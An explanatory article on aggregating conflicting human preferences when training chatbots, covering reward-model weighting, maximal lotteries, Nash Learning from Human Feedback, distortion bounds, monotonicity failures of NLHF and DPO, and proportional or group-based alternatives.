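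Suppose A, B and C in the 11-rater profile start with equal weights. Adding an exact copy of C splits C's weight evenly between the two versions. Defeating both then counts as much as defeating C did before, so C stays ahead of B.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies then have little effect if raters compare every pair often enough to reveal the true shares. The proof also assumes that preferences change gradually across the space, but a small change in wording can matter a lot. For example, two medical answers that differ only in one digit of a dose may be close together in the space, but raters should not treat them as copies. An odd answer far from all the others can also get a large weight, so beating it counts for a lot.

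The paper also includes a small test with trained neural networks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average rewards stayed about the same. The test shows that the effect can occur in a trained reward model, but it used one prompt, simulated raters and deliberately added copies. Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

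### Finer features reveal more conflict

The features also determine which disagreements a reward model can detect. If two answers have identical features, they must get the same reward, and training treats them as one answer. Dong and colleagues proved in June 2026 that the loss above the theoretical minimum is the sum of two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The *embedding loss* comes from treating different answers as the same, while the *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, even when the features distinguish the answers.

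Suppose that two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the features can't distinguish A from C, the model treats them as a single answer. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so on average it ties with the merged answer. Equal rewards fit this tie perfectly, and the agreement cost is zero. If a new feature separates A from C, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the model now has to fit the cycle. The best rewards are still equal, and the agreement cost now equals the previous embedding loss.

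Dong and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff in which features can be too coarse or too fine. They prove a lower bound on the excess loss with one term that shrinks as features become finer and another that reflects the cycles the features reveal. But finer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the rewards are otherwise unrestricted, because the reward doesn't have to depend on a new feature. In the example, the total stays the same. The decomposition is more useful for diagnosing whether the loss comes mainly from the embedding, which better features can improve, or from raters' preferences that don't fit any single reward, which show up as a large agreement cost.

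They tested the decomposition on simulated preferences and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. For the real data, they used features from pretrained sentence encoders. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Finer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so the rise in the total beyond that number probably comes from how they fitted the rewards or estimated the loss. They fitted simple rewards to groups of items with the same features, so the results don't show how large either part is in a deployed chatbot's reward model.

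## What can be learned instead of one fixed ranking?

A reward always ranks answers, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences, however detailed its features. But a chatbot doesn't need a ranking, because it writes each possible answer with some probability, and these probabilities can reflect a disagreement that no ranking fits. Developers can also train several rewards, or give different people different answers.

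### A lottery that no other lottery beats

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over the options. You can compare two lotteries by drawing one option from each, looking up the margin between them, and averaging over many draws. A *maximal lottery* has an average margin of at least zero against every other lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

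At least one maximal lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly pick an option, and the second pays the first the margin between the picks. Both players have the same choices, so neither can guarantee a profit. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each can avoid losing on average by picking at random with the right probabilities, and those probabilities form a maximal lottery.

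When three options form a cycle, the probability of each is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 11-rater profile, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the maximal lottery gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. Each option ties with it:

| Option | Average margin against the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | (7/11 × 1) − (1/11 × 7) = 0 |
| B | (1/11 × 3) − (3/11 × 1) = 0 |
| C | (3/11 × 7) − (7/11 × 3) = 0 |

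Any other lottery is a mixture of these options, so it ties too.

B is the most likely choice because its only defeat, to A, is by a single vote. A is three times as likely as C, even though nine of the 11 raters prefer C to A, because the lottery mostly picks B, and A beats B while C loses to it.

Randomness removes one conflict between the earlier rules. No method of choosing winners without randomness can satisfy reinforcement and always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, but maximal lotteries do both. They give a Condorcet winner all the probability. If the same lottery is maximal in two groups, it is also maximal when the groups merge, because their margins add. In the earlier example, nine raters form a balanced cycle and five others favour A. The maximal lottery gives each option a one-third probability in the first group and gives A all the probability in the second. The groups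 have no maximal lottery in common, so reinforcement doesn't restrict the merged result.

Maximal lotteries do not remove spoilers. If all 11 raters move C to the bottom, A becomes the Condorcet winner and B drops from 64 percent to zero, although nobody has changed their order of A and B. The result can also depend on one rater. In the earlier profile with 19 raters and five options, A gets 47 percent because it wins three matchups by one vote each. If one rater moves A below B, C and D, A's share falls to zero.

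### Training a policy that no other policy beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF; Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to chatbots. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the preference model compares answers in pairs, it can represent a cycle. With enough data, its estimate for a pair also doesn't depend on how often other answers appear, unlike a fitted reward.

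The developers then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, because if two competitors both use it, neither can do better by switching. For one prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, so the NLHF policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one.

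Exact copies do not affect the result either. If C appears twice in the 11-rater profile, the two versions share C's 1/11 and the other probabilities stay the same. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still matter, however close they are. For example, suppose A and B are tied, so an even mixture is maximal. Adding a paraphrase of A that ties with A and beats B by one vote would reduce B's probability to zero.

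A chatbot can write too many answers to solve this game directly, so developers use *self-play*, in which the policy competes with versions of itself. Simple self-play can go around in circles. If the policy mostly writes A, training favours C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD that dampens this movement. Each round has three steps:

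1. Mix the current policy with the starting model to create an opponent.
2. Estimate each answer's chance of beating an answer from this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by e^(step size × that chance), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

With a real language model, the policy and the opponent each generate an answer, the preference model compares them, and the result is the reward for that round.

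Munos and colleagues prove that the idealised algorithm approaches the equilibrium of the game with a drift penalty. After T rounds, the remaining distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. This guarantee is weak when τ is small. With τ = 0.008, the value used in the paper's experiments, the bound takes about 1.25 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

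Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise texts and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF in about 60 percent of comparisons, while pure self-play won 49 percent. They present this as an illustration rather than proof that NLHF is better. Because the experiment used a single AI judge, it also cannot show how well NLHF handles disagreement between people.

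### How much average benefit can be lost?

Comparisons don't reveal how much people care, so any method that relies on them can miss the answer with the highest average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst case, over all populations, of

(average value of the best possible policy) / (average value of the trained policy)

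A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy could provide as little as half the achievable benefit.

They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula using their own values:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(η × (value of a − value of b))

The main results assume that η, which measures how consistently people choose the option they value more, is the same for everyone. They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat one prompt at a time, so they don't account for errors in generalising to new prompts.

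Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5, and 2.5 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and the other answers at 0.01. The few who want A nearly always choose it, while the others choose against it only slightly more than half the time, so every pair of answers ends in a tie. A's average value is about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but the data contain no sign of which answer is A. A method can only guess, and with many answers it will rarely pick A, so it loses almost the full factor of 2.5 on average.

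If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

when there are many answers. For large η, this is about η/2. NLHF never does worse than this formula, so its guarantee is the best possible. The proof uses the fact that no policy beats NLHF's, including the one with the highest average value. NLHF must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with that policy, which limits how much lower its average value can be.

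Reward training without a drift penalty puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Its distortion is at least about η for large η and at most the square of the formula above, a bound of order η².

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

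The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because someone who always picks the better answer does not reveal how much better it is.

The difference between the methods is larger when the policy must stay close to the starting model. NLHF keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit, but the distortion of reward training can grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which almost all comparisons involve a popular answer C, which the starting model hardly ever writes. The rewards of A and B therefore mostly reflect how often each beats C. A is far better than B on average, but a small minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does. The policy cannot move to C, so training pushes it to B. If developers choose the pairs so that some answers tend to appear together, the distortion can be unlimited.

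These examples require the compared answers to differ greatly from those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the two match. All the results are about worst cases, so they don't show that NLHF usually provides more benefit than reward training. NLHF did better in one earlier example, where A had the highest average value and beat both other options by majority, but reward training chose B. In the Pell Grant example, NLHF would follow the majority and harm the low-income students, just as reward training does.

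### When support for an answer backfires

Holliday and colleagues tested NLHF and DPO on CoVal's 1,399 profiles. For the starting probabilities, they calculated how likely three open models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo) were to write each answer. They then computed the policy each method would ideally produce and checked how it changed when they altered the raters' rankings.

Under NLHF, moving an answer up a rater's ranking can make that answer less likely. For example, adding two raters with opposite rankings, A > B > C and C > B > A, to the 11-rater profile leaves every margin the same. If the second rater then switches to C > A > B, A's margin over B rises from 1 to 3, and the maximal lottery becomes A 3/13, B 7/13 and C 3/13. A's probability falls from 27 to 23 percent. With the larger margin over B, A would beat the old lottery, so the new one must give more probability to C, which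 beats A.

A strong drift penalty prevents an answer from losing probability when a rater moves it up. Holliday and colleagues prove that with complete rankings and no ties, this loss can happen only if the penalty's strength, τ, is below 1/8. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008. On one CoVal prompt with τ = 0.01, a single rater moving an answer up lowered its probability from 59 to 45 percent.

DPO doesn't have this problem, but adding a rater who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely. Suppose three raters rank A > C > B, C > A > B and C > B > A, and the starting model writes A and B equally often but almost never C. With β = 1 in the earlier formula for the trained policy, A gets 75.9 percent. Adding a fourth rater who ranks A > B > C lowers A to 75.0 percent and raises B. This happens because the new ballot also puts B above C, which had only a 9 percent chance under the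 model fitted to the first three ballots. That preference raises B's reward enough to outweigh the new ballot's votes for A.

A's lead over B in Borda points grows from 2 to 3. DPO's rewards follow the Borda order, but the gaps between rewards don't follow the gaps in Borda points. Holliday and colleagues describe a modified loss, *Borda-IPO*, that bases the probabilities directly on Borda points and avoids both problems.

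The effect can be much larger with real starting models, which often give one of the four answers a far higher probability than the rest. On one prompt, adding a rater who ranked an answer first reduced that answer's probability from 87 to 27 percent. On another, adding a rater who ranked an answer last raised that answer's probability from 7 to over 99 percent.

NLHF can also depend on the order of training stages. Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. Training on a balanced cycle changes nothing, so then training on a rater with A > B > C has the same effect as training on that rater alone. But if this rater comes first, the policy already favours A, and training on the cycle changes it again. DPO multiplies the probabilities by a fixed factor for each group, so the order makes no difference. On one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues divided the raters into two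 groups. The model trained with NLHF ended up writing one answer almost every time if the first group came first, and a different answer if the second did.

The table gives the rates for τ = 0.01 in NLHF and the usual setting of DPO, which corresponds to β = 10 in the earlier formula. Each range covers the three starting models.

| Problem | Among profiles that one rater can sway | Among all profiles tested |
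|---|---|---|
| NLHF: moving an answer up makes it less likely, or moving it down makes it more likely | 3.5–6.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| DPO: adding a rater who ranks an answer first makes it less likely, or adding one who ranks it last makes it more likely | 14–20% | 1.2–1.7% |
| NLHF: the order of two groups affects the result | – | At least 18–21% |

A change counts if it shifts the probabilities by at least one percentage point. The first column of rates covers only profiles in which one rater can cause a shift that large. There are between 105 and 211 of these, depending on the method and model. Holliday and colleagues prefer these rates because a low rate across all profiles is hardly reassuring if it only reflects how seldom a single rater matters.

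The order of training looks like the most serious problem in practice, since companies often train in stages. When the order mattered, the median shift was at least 35 percentage points for each model. However, a profile counts as affected if even one of the tested ways of dividing its raters gives different results, so the rate for a randomly chosen division would be lower.

Holliday and colleagues also trained the three models on CoVal rankings. DPO matched the calculations closely. NLHF mostly did, but it sometimes failed to move to a well-supported answer that had an extremely low probability under the starting model.

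### Giving each favourite its share

If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, a model trained with NLHF without a drift penalty gives that answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead giving each answer a probability close to the share of raters who like it best.

The simplest way would be to draw a rater at random and give that rater's favourite. But this requires knowing people's first choices, which can't be worked out from pairwise counts. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each option's share of first choices. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each other option, so their share can't be larger than A's lowest share of the votes in any pairwise comparison. The method makes each option's probability proportional to its limit.

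In the 11-rater profile, A's lowest share is 2/11 (against C), B's is 5/11 (against A), and C's is 4/11 (against B). These add up to 1, so they are also the final probabilities, and they happen to equal the true shares of first choices. In general, the lowest shares add up to more than 1, and scaling them down can leave an option with a probability below its share of first choices.

Proportional treatment rules out always choosing a Condorcet winner, because that option would get all the probability and leave none for other people's favourites. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually shifts probability towards options with high limits. At its extreme, it always picks a Condorcet winner.

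In rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, raters preferred the proportional method's choice to a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF and 77 percent for NLHF. But the proportional method gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share, whereas RLHF and NLHF gave some people's favourites nothing. In a test with a small language model and simulated preferences about colours, the proportional method's win rate against the original model was 62 percent, compared with 86 percent for DPO.

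The method counts only first choices, so an answer can get a substantial share even if most people rank it last. That may be acceptable for film recommendations or creative writing, but the method handles error badly, because a mistaken answer would get a share too.

### Several rewards and different answers for different people

Developers can also keep several rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for this, which four of them published in 2025. It fits a small *ensemble* of rewards so that their combined choices match the observed share of raters who prefer each answer. For the 11 raters, three rewards would be enough, one for each ranking, weighted 2/11, 5/11 and 4/11. Together they reproduce all three majorities exactly, which no single reward can do.

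The method does not require information about which group a rater belongs to. But its rewards may not correspond to real groups, since different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise counts. Developers also have to decide how to use the ensemble. They could show several answers, write a consensus answer, let users choose the reward that suits them, or pick a reward at random for each reply.

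If developers know which groups raters belong to, they can train a separate reward for each group. Suppose half the users value only answer A and the other half only B. Any policy that treats everyone alike satisfies half of them on average, while a policy that is given each user's group can satisfy everyone. Overlapping groups make this harder, because a young parent, for example, belongs to two groups but gets one answer. Training separately for every combination of ten groups could require more than a thousand policies, most of them with little training data.

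Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, solve this with one policy that depends on the user's group membership. The algorithm keeps a lottery for each group and blends the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison updates the lotteries and weights of the rater's groups. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that NLHF gives only to the population as a whole. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

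They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and expertise. The algorithms received only one simulated comparison per person. For each group, the researchers divided the average rating under the best single lottery by the average rating under the trained policy. For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF was worse for that group than random choice.

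The guarantee covers only groups that somebody named in advance, so a minority that nobody named could still do badly. The system must also know which of these groups each user belongs to. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a sample of the data.

Another option is to learn a separate reward for each person. Nobody makes enough comparisons to train a model of their own, so these methods assume that each person's reward is a different blend of a few shared components, and estimate that blend from a handful of the person's choices. This still requires data about every individual. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

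### Who decides the default?

All of these methods still need shared rules. A new user has no history, and some answers affect people other than the user, so a company must decide which requests the chatbot refuses for everyone and how far users can change its behaviour. The company also decides which groups to name and which answers are eligible for a share.

The choice of default can matter a lot, as it does for CoVal's question about immigrants and jobs. The even-handed answer, C, is the Condorcet winner, so NLHF without a drift penalty would give it to everyone. If a tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the method of Kim and colleagues would give C 42.5 percent of the time, D, which blames capitalism, 27.5 percent, B 17.5 percent and A 12.5 percent. The company would have to decide whether two users asking the same political question should get different answers by chance.
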